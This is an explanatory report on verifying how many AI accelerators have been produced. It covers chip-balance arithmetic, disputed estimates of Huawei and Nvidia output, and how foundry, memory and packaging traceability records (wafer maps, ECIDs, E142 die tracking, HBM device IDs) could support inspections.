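# Factory traceability records as evidence of how many AI chips were made

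## What a chip balance is and why its production figure is still an estimate

Traceability records are the files in which chip factories, memory makers and packaging plants log the history of individual wafers, dies and packages. Manufacturers keep them to trace defects to their cause and to raise the share of chips that work, but the same files might also help to establish how many AI chips the world has made. To verify such a count, a government or inspectorate would draw up a chip balance, an account in which the chips a country makes, trades, retires and holds must add up. For now, the production figure would have to come from outside analysts, who estimate it from company revenue, factory capacity and press leaks.

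Interest in counting AI chips comes mostly from proposals for international agreements on AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues for tracking chips and their supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres, because developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites, while the chips come from few suppliers. The chips to be counted are AI accelerators, the packaged processors that do the heavy arithmetic of AI work.

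An accelerator starts as a wafer, a disc of silicon 12 inches across. A foundry, such as Taiwan's TSMC, makes chips to other companies' designs. It processes wafers in lots of typically 25 and prints many copies of the same rectangular circuit, the die, on each wafer. After testing, a saw cuts the wafer into dozens of usable dies; the share that work is the yield. Memory makers stack memory dies to form high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packager then sets one or more processor dies beside several HBM stacks on an interposer, a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring, and encloses them as a single device, the package. Nvidia's Blackwell has two processor dies and eight HBM stacks. The research group Epoch AI points out that "chip" can mean either the die or the finished package, and this ambiguity can double a count. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke in late 2025 of six million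 Blackwell GPUs, he was counting the dies in three million packages.

### The account and its errors

For one country and one period, the balance is:

opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements = closing stock

A hypothetical country begins the year with 100 accelerators, imports 10, exports 20 and scraps 5. At the end of the year, inspectors count 125 in its data centres. Their conclusion depends on the production figure they already have.

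| | Correct estimate, nothing hidden | Estimate 10 too high, nothing hidden | Estimate 10 too low, 10 chips hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| True production | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Production in the account | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Expected closing stock | 125 | 135 | 125 |
| Inspectors' count | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| Apparent hidden stock | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Real hidden stock | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In the middle case, inspectors look for ten chips that nobody made, and even an honest government can't show them. In the last case, the balance adds up, so nobody looks. Errors in the import and export figures have the same effect, but the foreign seller also has records of a legal import, while only the factory has records of production.

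The errors also don't cancel out over time, because the opening stock is usually a sum of earlier production estimates. For example, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, estimates the installed stock of Nvidia's H100, H200 and H800 accelerators at 3.56 million by adding 900,000 for the years to 2023, 2.5 million for 2024 and 160,000 for 2025. The 2024 figure is itself 3.5 million chips minus an estimated 1 million of another model. If a method underestimates production by 10% every year, the total stock will also be 10% too low.

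### How outsiders estimate production

Analysts can start at the factory and work forward:

accelerators = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per accelerator

Yield, the share of dies that work, is the largest source of uncertainty in the production figure. Suppose a foundry runs 10,000 wafers with room for 80 dies each, for an accelerator that needs two. At a 30% yield the wafers give 120,000 accelerators, but at 5% they give only 20,000. Both percentages appear in published estimates for the Ascend accelerators designed by Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. The bank Mizuho put the yield of the Ascend 910C at around 30%, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, cite estimates for Ascend chips of between 5% and 20%.

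A working die also needs memory and packaging to become a finished chip, so analysts look for whichever input runs out first. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the consultancy SemiAnalysis, estimated that China had bought 13 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. It forecast that SMIC, the Chinese foundry, would make enough dies in 2025 for about a million 910Cs and nearly half a million of the older 910Bs, but that a shortage of memory would limit Huawei to 805,000 finished Ascends. This method is sensible as long as the chips keep using the same inputs. Patel and colleagues also predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and they thought slower kinds of memory were a poor substitute. Huawei used a slower kind anyway, and Epoch AI's median estimate of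 2026 output is 1.5 million, half of it a new model that uses no HBM.

Packaging capacity gives a looser limit on production. TSMC does not publish its capacity for CoWoS, the process that joins dies and memory in nearly all high-end accelerators. Epoch AI therefore estimates it by interpolating linearly between year-end figures from the trade press, such as 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month for the end of 2025.

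The other route starts from TSMC's revenue, which the company reports by process generation. In the last quarter of 2025, its 3-nanometre wafers brought in $8.01 billion. Epoch AI divides that by a price of $20,000 a wafer and gets 400,000 wafers. Its low and high prices, $17,000 and $22,000, would give about 471,000 and 364,000. SemiAnalysis had 385,000 for the same quarter, and Epoch AI's quarterly counts for 2025 were 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's. These counts cover wafers for all kinds of customers, including phone makers.

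To estimate accelerator production, analysts divide the designer's revenue by the price per device, shift the result back by the two months or more between making the parts and selling the product, and add unsold inventory. Epoch AI names three sources of error: the chip volumes, the conversion from chips to components, and the inventories, which companies report in dollars, not units.

Huang has given totals for Nvidia, which allow a rare check on such estimates. Epoch AI's revenue model estimates that Nvidia shipped 2.54 million Blackwells through October 2025, about 15% below his figure of three million. For Hopper, the previous generation, the model's estimate of 4.3 million is about 8% above his figure of 4 million. Nvidia is a listed company that publishes quarterly accounts and comments on its product mix, so outsiders probably can't make estimates much more accurate than these. Epoch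 AI has no such model for Huawei and combines the volumes that other analysts have published.

### Huawei's output in 2025

Adamson and colleagues compare two of those analysts' estimates, 146,000 from SemiAnalysis and 95,000 from Bloomberg. The first is 54% higher. Both figures are in "B300-equivalents" rather than chips, because the think tank scaled each estimate by processing performance, counting roughly five 910Cs as one Nvidia B300.

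The original figures look rather different. SemiAnalysis's figure comes from Patel and colleagues, who estimated 805,000 Ascends, including 653,000 910Cs. Bloomberg's comes from people familiar with Huawei's plans. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, the Gulf News reprint of the Bloomberg story, gives up to a million dies for 2025 and about 300,000 910Cs. Since a 910C holds two dies, SemiAnalysis's count comes to about 1.46 million dies if the rest were single-die 910Bs, 46% above Bloomberg's upper figure. For the 910C alone, SemiAnalysis's count is more than twice Bloomberg's. Bloomberg's die count also includes dies in inventory and depends on Huawei's internal guesses about yield, and both estimates date from September 2025, with months of production left in the year. If a treaty did not specify whether to count dies or 910Cs, the gap between the same two sources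 could be taken as either about half or a factor of two.

Other figures widen the range. Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the ceiling was 200,000 (Zafar, *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*). Mizuho forecast 700,000, and TrendForce (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report of more than 800,000.

Later counts are near the top of the range of earlier estimates. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* gives about 812,000 chips shipped in China in 2025, based on data from the market research firm IDC that Reuters had seen, and Epoch AI gives 800,000 produced. These figures make the SemiAnalysis total look more accurate than Bloomberg's, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI's number probably draws on the earlier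 estimates and shipments within China are different from production.

Kessler's figure of 200,000 may have been wrong by a factor of four, or it may have counted something different from the other estimates. Adamson and colleagues observe that every known teardown of a Huawei accelerator had found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, which Huawei had stockpiled before the rules tightened. Most projections of Chinese output therefore rest on models of what the factories could make, with no direct evidence of what they did make. If Kessler meant accelerators with Chinese-made dies and the others meant everything Huawei assembled, the figures need not conflict. Anyone compiling a chip balance would have to choose what to count, because counting finished accelerators makes the stockpiled dies Chinese production in the year of packaging, while counting dies makes them imports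 from an earlier year.

### What a small error does to a deep cut

How accurate the count must be depends on its use. In one proposal, from an online exchange about US-China deals, each country would destroy a fraction of its AI chips once AI reaches some level of capability. Its proponent expects that each country's intelligence agencies could probably estimate the other's stock to within 5% without much trouble. The proponent argues that neither government would start hiding chips until late, so ordinary business records would exist, and that both could use the negotiations to show what they hold.

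A critic replying to the proposal doubts this. Public estimates vary widely, as with Huawei, and the critic does not expect intelligence agencies to produce better estimates than independent researchers in the next few years. Governments could perhaps reveal the true numbers if they wanted to. But China and the United States might each rationally distrust documents written and shared by the other's chipmakers, especially if they had to settle the matter quickly.

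The arithmetic favours caution. Let a country own 100 accelerators and hide 5. Inspectors count 95, and the deal destroys 90% of those, or 85.5. The country keeps 9.5 declared chips and the 5 hidden ones, 14.5 in all, where the deal meant to leave 10. It has 45% more than its allowance. If a country hides a share *h* of its stock and the deal destroys a share *d* of what inspectors count, the share left is

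(1 − *d*)(1 − *h*) + *h* = (1 − *d*) + *dh*

The excess, *dh*, is never larger than the hidden share itself, but it becomes dangerous when few chips are supposed to remain. If 5% of all chips are hidden, destroying half of the declared chips leaves 52.5% of the total instead of 50%, which hardly matters. Destroying 99% of the declared chips leaves nearly 6% instead of 1%.

The evidence so far favors the critic. A 15% undercount, about what Epoch AI's model produced for Blackwell, would let a country keep 23.5 of every 100 chips after a 90% cut, instead of 10. Kessler's official figure was the furthest from the later counts, although a public statement to Congress may not reflect the best intelligence a government has. But the proponent's hope also rested on the existence of ordinary records, and the critic objects that the other side would have no reason to believe them.

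### Four tests for a factory record

Whether a record deserves belief comes down to four properties, and it can have some without the others.

A chip balance is accurate if its entries are true, but entries can be wrong without anyone lying. If a wafer breaks and a technician throws away the pieces, but the factory's software still lists 25 wafers in the lot, the count of dies will be too high.

A traceability record is complete if it includes every chip the factory made. If a plant ran one lot in fifty with the logging switched off, every entry in its record would be true, but 2% of its output would be missing. This is the worst failure for anyone worried about hidden stock, because an inspector checks the record by comparing entries with chips, and a missing entry leaves nothing to compare.

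A record is authentic if it comes from its stated source and nobody has altered it since. Even if the foundry's own file has no errors, a ministry could delete two lots from the copy before inspectors receive it.

Last, a record is disclosable if a verifier can see it without learning secrets that its owner will not release. A file with the test result of every die reveals the yield, which outsiders have guessed at anywhere from 5% to 30%, and a competitor would want that number as much as an inspector would. For that reason alone, a foundry might refuse to show an accurate and complete record of everything it made.

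## The records a foundry keeps on each processor die

A foundry builds up its records step by step, so this example follows an invented lot through the factory. The lot starts with 25 wafers, each with room for 60 large processor dies. The factory scraps one wafer along the way and tests the 1,440 dies on the other 24. Of these, 1,008 pass, a yield of 70%.

### From blank wafer to finished wafer

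The first record is of the lot start, when the factory releases 25 blank wafers under one lot number and a laser marks an identifier on each wafer. An older patent, reproduced on USPTO.report, describes a factory that inscribes the lot number and wafer number outside the array of dies. Any die can then be identified by its lot, wafer and position on the wafer. Secrest's *Die Traceability* notes that the mark can also be a two-dimensional code, for which SEMI, the trade association of chip equipment makers, has a standard.

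After that, factory software called the manufacturing execution system (MES) sends each lot to its next machine and logs what happened there and when. A modern process has more than 1,400 steps, according to *Why traceability matters*, a 2026 post by Siemens, which sells such software. Many of the log entries come straight from the machines. In the set-up described in Critical Manufacturing's *Sub Material Tracking E90*, a machine sends a signal when it starts on a wafer, and the MES "tracks in" that wafer; a second signal tracks it out. E90 is a standard that SEMI last revised in November 2025. Under it, machines also report each wafer's path inside them, as Kontron AIS's *SEMI E90* explains.

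If every step handled wafers one at a time, the 25 wafers would leave about 70,000 such entries. The real number would be lower because some machines treat whole batches, but still far more than anyone could type in by hand. The step log is therefore probably the most accurate of the foundry's records and the one that would take the most work to falsify consistently.

The 25 wafers in a lot don't always travel together. Because the MES tracks each wafer separately, engineers can try several variations of a process within one lot, as Critical Manufacturing's *Advanced MES Capabilities for Semiconductor* (2024) describes. The software splits the lot into groups, applies a different recipe to each and merges them again at a set point, keeping a full history for every wafer. Such trials are routine because an engineer who wants to change a process must first run experimental wafers and review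 the test results, according to *Semiconductor Fabs III*, a forum post about factory work. Some of the wafers a foundry makes are therefore never meant for sale.

Rework adds entries without adding wafers. If a machine prints a pattern slightly out of line, the factory can often strip off the light-sensitive coating and print the pattern again, so the wafer passes through the same step twice. Scrapping a wafer leaves it with fewer entries. In the invented lot, the factory scraps wafer 12 at step 700, and its history ends there with a scrap entry.

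A verifier should check scrap entries closely. If the foundry only pretended to scrap wafer 12 and finished it in secret, it would gain about 42 good dies, or 4% on top of the 1,008. Because factories do scrap wafers, an inspector could not detect this from the lot's totals alone, but one with access to the machines' entries could check whether wafer 12 appeared in any of them after step 700.

### Wafer test and the wafer map

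When a wafer is finished, a machine called a prober presses fine contacts onto each die in turn, and a tester checks whether the circuits work. The prober reads the identifier on the wafer and produces a wafer map, a file that lists the result for every die by row and column. The file's header gives the machine, the date and the layout. According to Secrest, the factory then passes the map to the machine that picks dies for packaging, which takes only the good ones. An error in the map costs money within days, because the packager would package dead dies and throw working ones away.

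Versions of the map can differ for good reasons. In the invented lot, 990 dies pass at the first attempt. The factory suspects a dirty contact and retests 90 of the 450 failures, and 30 of them pass, which brings the total to 1,020. Software then compares the dies with one another and rejects 12 whose readings were within the limits but unusually far from the average, leaving 1,008. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain*, Nitza Basoco of the tester maker Teradyne confirms that processing after the test can still change a die from good to bad. A foundry could truthfully report 990, 1,020 or 1,008 good dies, so an agreement would have to specify which version of the map to use.

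Wafer test also doesn't have to happen at the foundry. yieldWerx, which sells yield-analysis software, gives the example of a lot of 25 wafers that arrives from the factory and is split into three test lots of eight, eight and nine, each with a new name and possibly its own test equipment. If an outside company tests the wafers for the chip's designer, the foundry may know only that it shipped 24 good wafers, and it would have no direct knowledge of the 1,008.

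### The identity number inside the die

The mark on the wafer is of no use once the dies are cut apart. To keep each die linked to its wafer, a tester can write an electronic chip ID (ECID) into the die, usually by permanently blowing tiny fuses. A digital chip's ECID typically contains its lot, wafer, x and y position and the version of the test program, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Untrusted Analog Components Add Risks For Critical Infrastructure*. The tester writes part of this at wafer test and can add more after packaging. Even small controller chips have such numbers. STMicroelectronics' *How to obtain and use the STM32 96-bit UID* (2024) describes a 96-bit identifier made up of the lot number, the wafer number and the die's x and y coordinates.

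Nvidia has disclosed an exact layout for several of its older Tegra processors, which went into tablets and other small devices. The layout is in the code of U-Boot, an open-source program that starts up such devices. The software reads the fuses and joins their contents into one 64-bit number:

| Field | Bits | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Chip model | 4 | 16 |
| Vendor | 4 | 16 |
| Factory | 6 | 64 |
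| Lot | 26 | 67,108,864 |
| Wafer | 6 | 64 |
| X position | 9 | 512 |
| Y position | 9 | 512 |

The lot code has five characters, each a digit or a letter, so there are 36⁵ (about 60.5 million) possible codes, which just fit into 26 bits. All the dies on one wafer share the first 46 bits and differ only in the last 18, which hold each die's position on the wafer.

Anyone who reads such a number therefore learns which wafer the die came from. If inspectors found a die from wafer 12 of the invented lot, they would know the scrap entry was false. If the foundry had mixed the 42 extra dies with the 1,008 recorded ones, inspectors who read 75 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one extra die. But a government that went to this trouble would more likely put the extra chips in a secret data centre, where no inspector would sample them.

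Inspectors may learn less from newer chips. NVIDIA's *System ECID Information*, part of the documentation for its car computers, describes a 512-bit ECID and a function that returns it in hashed form, which is hard to reverse. An inspector could still compare a hashed ECID with a list, but could not read the wafer number from it, and so would depend on whoever held the list. Hashing also helps the manufacturer keep its yield private, because an outsider who collects enough plain ECIDs can see which wafer positions produce chips that rarely reach the market.

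The standard for reading the number from outside is IEEE 1149.1-2013, from the engineers' association IEEE. It covers the test access port, a small set of pins through which engineers test chips already on a circuit board. The 2013 revision added an optional instruction called ECIDCODE and an optional register for the number (IEEE, 2013). The standard also provides a general format for ECIDs and languages for programming and reading them (Electronic Products & Technology, 2017). Makers can add their own fields, such as the highest speed at which the chip passed its tests.

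An inspector can read an ECID without opening the chip's package by connecting an adapter to the port's four or five pins. The adapter sends in the binary code for ECIDCODE, the chip selects the ECID register, and the adapter shifts out the register's contents. Data moves one bit at a time in both directions, in the sequence that IEEE's working group describes for all such instructions. C. J. Clark, who chaired the group, told IEEE-USA InSight in 2013 that suitable tools cost less than $250. At that price, inspectors could afford to read thousands of chips, and their main expense would be staff time spent reaching the pins in working servers.

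Clark also thought it realistic that most digital chips would have ECIDs with grading information five years after the standard took hold. That may have been too optimistic. SC Magazine's *Detecting and reducing counterfeit chips* calls the ECID "far from universal", though it says the idea has caught on for complex devices such as processors. Simple parts such as capacitors have no memory to store a number, and nor do many analogue chips and sensors. These gaps are a serious problem for buyers worried about counterfeits, but they hardly affect a chip balance because AI accelerators are among the most complex chips.

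### Why factories keep the records, and for how long

Besides improving yields, Secrest says, tracing dies helps manufacturers connect final test results with events in the factory and isolate problems that appear after the sale. If one wafer or one machine caused a fault, the manufacturer can recall a few hundred chips instead of a whole year's output.

The best public demonstration comes from Intel. Riordan, Miller and colleagues (1999), in *Microprocessor reliability performance as a function of die location*, studied early failures among a million processors. Intel already programmed traceability data into every unit routinely, so the team knew where each die had been on its wafer. Dies near the edge were less reliable than dies near the centre, and early failures varied twice as much from wafer to wafer as from lot to lot. The records were detailed enough to identify particular machines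 that caused failures, and according to Secrest, engineers then fixed the step responsible. Intel would have missed much of this if it had kept records only of lots.

A factory that wants such results has a strong reason to keep accurate records, because wrong wafer numbers would send its engineers looking for faults in the wrong machines. It has less reason to keep complete records. If 20,000 of the million processors had been missing from Intel's data, dies at the edge would still have looked worse than dies at the centre. Recalls and customer returns give a stronger reason for completeness, because the manufacturer has to find the history of one particular chip and soon notices a missing entry. This applies only to chips that customers might send back, and a government that took chips in secret would be unlikely to return a faulty one.

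Neither TSMC nor Samsung appears to have published how long it keeps these records. A chip balance would need that information because its opening stock includes chips made in earlier years. If a foundry deleted its records after three years, the count of older chips would still depend on analysts' estimates.

The uses of the data allow a rough guess at how long a foundry keeps them. Detailed machine readings lose much of their value once a process is mature, while the link from a die to its wafer stays useful for as long as customers can return the chip. The link also takes up very little space. At 64 bits each, the identity numbers of the 1,440 dies in the invented lot fill 11,520 bytes, and those from a million such wafers would fit into half a gigabyte. Storage costs would give a foundry no reason to delete them, though a lawyer might advise it because old records can be used against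 the company.

### Practice at Intel, TSMC and Samsung

Intel has said more than the other two. Apart from the 1999 study, it explains on a support page that the lot code on its boxed Xeon processors is for traceability. According to Intel, many processors share the same code, so the code identifies a batch, not a die. In 2025 the company went further with a programme called Assured Supply Chain. Intel (2025) promises customers a digital record of the countries where a processor was fabricated, sorted, assembled and tested. The offer began with selected processors for business PCs, which follow a fixed route through particular factories. Intel could evidently produce such a record for outsiders, but it had to set up a special production route first, and the record lists places rather than quantities.

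TSMC makes most of the world's AI processors, but the public evidence that it keeps a record of each chip's identity is indirect. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, Cankaya argues that the company should seal its archive of these identities against tampering. Cankaya writes in one place that TSMC has the archive "in all likelihood" and in another that it "most definitely" does, but cites no TSMC document for either claim. Cankaya reasons that the ECID standard is more than ten years old, and that it would be surprising if TSMC used neither the standard nor a numbering system of its own.

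The standard is weak support for this because the ECID is an optional part of it and IEEE's standards are voluntary. Manufacturers' practice is better evidence. Intel numbered its dies at least 14 years before IEEE described how. Nvidia's Tegra processors, which TSMC made, had fuses recording the factory, lot, wafer and position, and the Linux kernel lists the same fuses for "Tegra30 and later". TSMC has therefore made at least some dies with full identity numbers for Nvidia, which now designs most AI accelerators. Nvidia is unlikely to have stopped doing this for processors that sell for tens of thousands of dollars.

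It is less clear whether TSMC holds the list. Cankaya assumes that the tester writes the ECID while the die is still at the factory. If an outside company tests the wafers, as in yieldWerx's example, the list might be in that company's database or the designer's. TSMC would still have the lot and wafer numbers and the layout of the dies, and if the ECID simply combines these, TSMC could work out every possible number. For the invented lot, that would be 24 × 60 = 1,440 numbers, but TSMC would not know which 1,008 of them belonged to working dies.

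TSMC almost certainly keeps a log of its wafers, since nobody could run a process of over a thousand steps without one. Nearly all AI processors probably have an identity number. TSMC plausibly has a complete list of these numbers going back several years, but so far this is an inference from how the industry works. The same is true of Samsung, which does not appear to have described its archive either.

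### What a verifier could count

With all the foundry's records of the invented lot on the table, a verifier would see these figures:

| Record | Figures for the lot | Why the number may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Lot start | 25 wafers with room for 1,500 dies | Includes the wafer that the factory later scraps |
| MES log | 24 wafers finished, 1 scrapped | Rework repeats some steps |
| Tester log | 1,530 tests on 1,440 dies | Includes 90 retests |
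| Final wafer maps | 1,008 dies passed, 432 failed | Earlier versions give 990 or 1,020 passes |
| List of ECIDs | 1,440 or 1,008 numbers | Depends on whether failed dies get one |

The safest method is to count distinct wafers and die positions rather than entries. Every wafer must end up finished or scrapped, and every position on a finished wafer must end up passed or failed. In the example, 24 finished wafers and 1 scrapped wafer add up to 25, and 1,008 passed positions and 432 failed ones add up to 1,440. Retests and rework don't change these totals, because they only add entries for wafers and dies already counted.

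Failed dies may not have ECIDs, because a factory may decide they aren't worth identifying. In Semiconductor Engineering's article on trust, Lee Harrison of Siemens EDA, which makes chip design software, sees no point in giving a secure identity to a die that fails. If the factory took the same view of ECIDs, its list would have 1,008 entries, and the 432 failed dies would have no ID. This would matter only if some of those dies partly worked. The verifier would then want to see them destroyed, because they couldn't be identified by an ECID later.

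Companies sell many dies that only partly work. Intel's second-generation Xeon Phi, a processor for scientific computing, had 76 cores on the die, but Intel sold it only with 64, 68 or 72 of them switched on (University of Texas at Austin, 2021). Intel could still sell a die with four dead cores as the best product in the range, and one with twelve as the cheapest. Suppose that 200 of the 432 failures in the invented lot are good enough for a slower accelerator. The foundry then has 1,008 dies for its main product and 1,208 that it can sell in total. A limit on AI chips would need a performance threshold to determine which figure to use. That threshold would have to refer to what the die can do, since a later customer might find a way to switch the disabled parts back on.

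Experimental wafers cause a similar problem. If two of the 24 wafers were part of a trial, about 84 of the passing dies might stay in the factory, and sales records would show only 924. The foundry would have done nothing improper, but the 84 dies could still go into accelerators. A verifier who counted dies from wafer maps instead of sales records would include them, and would then have to ask where they went.

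The records also have gaps that come from the way factories handle material. Siemens warns that data can disappear when a lot splits or a die moves, and that records kept by lot lose the necessary detail once a saw cuts the wafer. The company wants to sell a remedy, so it may exaggerate how often this happens, but the problem is real. If the 24 finished wafers become three test lots of eight and the link for one lot goes missing, the parent lot seems to have lost eight wafers, and the test records show eight wafers with no known source. A verifier who knew only the parent lot would be short of 480 dies, a third of the total. A technician can restore the link from the laser marks while the wafers are whole, but only from the ECID after they are cut.

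yieldWerx's own example shows how easily questions arise. One of its wafers has 553 dies, which the packager divides between two assembly lots of 220 and 233. The two lots add up to 453. The other 100 dies presumably failed the wafer test, but only the wafer map could confirm it.

Dies without an ECID are most at risk of becoming untraceable between the saw and the finished package. The inspection equipment maker Onto Innovation points out that they may travel loose on tape or in trays, and that until someone marks them, their origin depends on accounting and careful record-keeping. John Carulli of Advantest, which makes test equipment, told Semiconductor Engineering that a trustworthy system must cover all dies, with gaps no larger than about one in a million. No foundry has published a figure for how close it comes. Several experts in the same article say that packaging plants keep less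 thorough records than foundries. But Huntley's *Traceability and Security across the Supply Chain* explains that a SEMI data format, E142, can carry each die's history into the package.

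## The records that tie memory stacks and dies to a finished accelerator

In the invented example, the foundry's 1,008 good dies go to a packager, which joins two dies to eight HBM stacks in each accelerator, making 504 packages. Nvidia's Blackwell has the same layout.

Packagers, like foundries, keep records to trace failures, but these records can also serve as a cross-check in a chip balance. The foundry counts dies, the memory maker counts stacks, and the packager counts both as they arrive, so a company that wanted to hide accelerators would have to make all of these counts agree.

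### How a packager records where each die went

Maps usually follow SEMI's E142 format, which dates from 2006. Each map covers one carrier, which according to SEMI (2024) can be a wafer, a frame, a strip or a tray. A frame holds a wafer while a saw cuts it, and a strip is a panel on which the packager builds many packages side by side. Critical Manufacturing's example map, for a wafer with 520 dies, contains the wafer's identifier, its lot, the die size and a grid of 27 by 26 positions. The grid has 702 positions, more than the number of dies, because a round wafer doesn't fill a rectangle.

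Dave Huntley works for PDF Solutions, which sells tracking software, and chairs the SEMI task force for E142. He describes how the same data model continues past the wafer and strip to the multi-die package, the tape and reel in which distributors receive parts, and the circuit board. In Knack's *Thought Leader Article, Dave Huntley, PDF Solutions* (2021), he explains that when a machine picks a die off a wafer and places it on a strip, it uploads the die's old and new positions. The new position consists of X and Y coordinates, which identify the package on the strip, and a "layout path", which identifies the place inside the package. Anyone with the strip's identifier and these two entries can find every die in the package, the wafer it came from and its position on that wafer.

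In a high-end accelerator, the dies usually go onto a wafer of interposers, which the packager cuts up later. The entries for one accelerator from the invented lot might look like this:

| Move | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| First processor die | Wafer 7, position (4, 3) | Interposer wafer 2, position (5, 2), site "processor A" |
| Second processor die | Wafer 7, position (5, 3) | Interposer wafer 2, position (5, 2), site "processor B" |
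| One of eight memory stacks | Tray 31, pocket (2, 6) | Interposer wafer 2, position (5, 2), site "memory 1" |
| Cut interposer with its dies | Interposer wafer 2, position (5, 2) | Tray 88, pocket (1, 4) |
| Marking of the package | Tray 88, pocket (1, 4) | Package 317 |

An engineer traces package 317 backwards from the last row. The tray pocket leads to the interposer, which leads to ten sites, and each site leads to a wafer position or a tray pocket.

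The alternative to this tracking by coordinates is to put a serial number on every device and have each machine read it. A Micron patent on USPTO.report describes an early version, in which a laser cuts a coded pattern of holes into each device's metal frame and an optical reader identifies the device at every assembly step. Serial numbers are simple to look up, but Siemens' *Single Device Tracking* notes that small devices may not have room for one, that marking can damage them, and that every machine on the line needs a reader. Coordinates need no mark on the die, but software has to infer a die's history from the whole sequence of moves, so the trace fails if one move is missing.

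Packagers can combine the two. UTAC, a packaging company, engraves an identifier on the substrate and, when it attaches the dies, links each die's wafer coordinates to its substrate coordinates. It marks each package with a two-dimensional code before cutting the packages apart. The code is readable even if the chip doesn't work, which would help inspectors with packages that failed their final test. Reading an electronic identity usually requires a working chip.

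Two machines can give the same die different coordinates. On a wafer ten dies across, column 4 from the left is column 7 from the right. *Major Revision Underway for SEMI E142* (Sun, 2026) warns that the coordinates in wafer test data depend on the prober and its settings and probably don't match those of E142. SEMI's task force planned a ballot in August and September 2026 on a standard way to convert between them. This is a minor problem for counting chips, because a mix-up would link an accelerator to the wrong die's test results but wouldn't change the number of dies.

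Speed should not be an obstacle either. Siemens says that most manufacturers can't track individual devices without slowing production, but that its own software handles more than 300 transactions per second. Three million Blackwell packages with ten parts each would take 30 million placements. With one transaction per placement, the software could log them all in about 28 hours. Even with ten, it would need less than two weeks. Tracking is much harder for makers of cheap chips, who handle far more units at much lower prices.

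### Dies without an identity number

Because the coordinates belong to the carrier, a packager can trace a die that has no ECID. PDF Solutions' *Exensio Assembly Operations* (2026) describes a medical device maker that used modules with six dies each, none of them traced individually. Whenever one unit failed, the company had to scrap or recall a whole lot of more than 5,000 units, at a cost of about $25 million. After the packager began tracking individual dies, the company could narrow each failure to between 100 and 200 units.

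The other customer, a maker of mobile devices, wanted to match dies within a module by their wafer test results. None of the dies had an ECID, so the software tracked them by position through several subcontractors and passed the results on to the final test. These are a vendor's success stories about unnamed customers, but the second is useful evidence that dies can still be traced after a handover between companies, where a verifier would most expect to lose track of them.

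Without such software, people have to do the work by hand. In *DTT*, Custodio, dela Fuente and Abug (2025) describe how operators at the chipmaker Ampleon typed in each device that had no barcode. *DTT* calls this method effective for small volumes but impractical for large ones.

AI processors probably do have ECIDs, in which case the coordinates provide a second identity from a different source. When the packager's machines move a die, they log its wafer and position, which should match those in its ECID. At final test, software can read the ECID and compare it with the log. If the packager took a die from the supposedly scrapped wafer 12 and logged it as coming from wafer 7, the two would disagree. The packager could still falsify both the log and the test data, but it would have to do so for every die it wanted to hide.

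### What identifies a memory stack

An HBM stack is itself assembled from several dies. Samsung calls the memory layers C-dies and the layer underneath, which communicates with the processor, the B-die or base die (ServeTheHome, *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). SK hynix said at the same conference that it puts up to 16 memory dies on one base die (ServeTheHome, *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). TechInsights (2025) found eight memory dies and a base die in each stack of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell model. If the invented example uses the same kind of stack, its 4,032 stacks contain 36,288 dies, or 36 for every processor die.

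The stack has an electronic identity too. JEDEC, the standards body for the memory industry, defines an 82-bit register called DEVICE_ID in JESD235A, its standard for HBM2:

| Field | Bits | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 4 | Codes for Samsung, SK hynix and Micron |
| Place of manufacture | 4 | Code chosen by the manufacturer |
| Year | 8 | Years since 2011 |
| Week | 8 | Week of the year |
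| Serial number | 34 | Unique for each device |
| Model and features | 24 | Capacity, stack height, working channels and others |

The serial number alone has about 17 billion possible values, so memory makers won't run out of them soon. Unlike the Tegra ECID, the register has no field for the wafer or the position on it. An inspector would learn that a stack came from, say, SK hynix in week 20 of a certain year, but only SK hynix could link the serial number to particular wafers.

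The register also doesn't list the memory dies in the stack. JEDEC requires an ID for each channel as well as one for the whole device, so that makers can identify the device more finely if they want to. Broadcom's *StrataDNX HBM Configuration and Debugging Guide* (2021) describes HBM2 stacks in which each of the four memory dies has two channels of its own, so a maker could use channel IDs to tell those dies apart. Otherwise the dies are hard to distinguish from outside. Micron describes the memory dies in its HBM2E stacks as identical except for the height of the top one.

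The memory makers almost certainly know more. SK hynix tests the base wafers and the memory wafers, then tests the finished stacks before they go to the packager. It would need to link these results to find out why a stack failed. Coordinates can also identify dies in a stack, with the layer as a third dimension. A memory die's history would then consist of its original position on the wafer and its place in the stack.

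Inspectors could probably read a stack's identity inside a finished accelerator. JEDEC's standard lets users read DEVICE_ID at any time through a small test port, without losing the memory's contents. Broadcom's guide to a family of network chips describes a command that reads the temperature of each stack in the assembled package through this port. A designer could presumably provide a similar command for the serial number. Cadence, which sells chip design software, lists Device ID among the instructions its HBM3 model supports, so the instruction remained in use after HBM2, although its fields may have changed.

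With a command that reads the identifiers of an accelerator's memory stacks, inspectors could sample accelerators in a data centre and ask the memory maker when it delivered their stacks, and to whom. If the packager still listed one of those stacks as unused stock, its record would be false.

### Which company holds which record

Each handover produces two records of the same goods:

| Handover | Record of the sender | Record of the receiver |
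|---|---|---|
| Foundry to packager | Wafers shipped, with their maps | Wafers received, dies placed |
| Foundry to memory maker, if it buys its base dies | Base dies shipped | Base dies received, stacks built |
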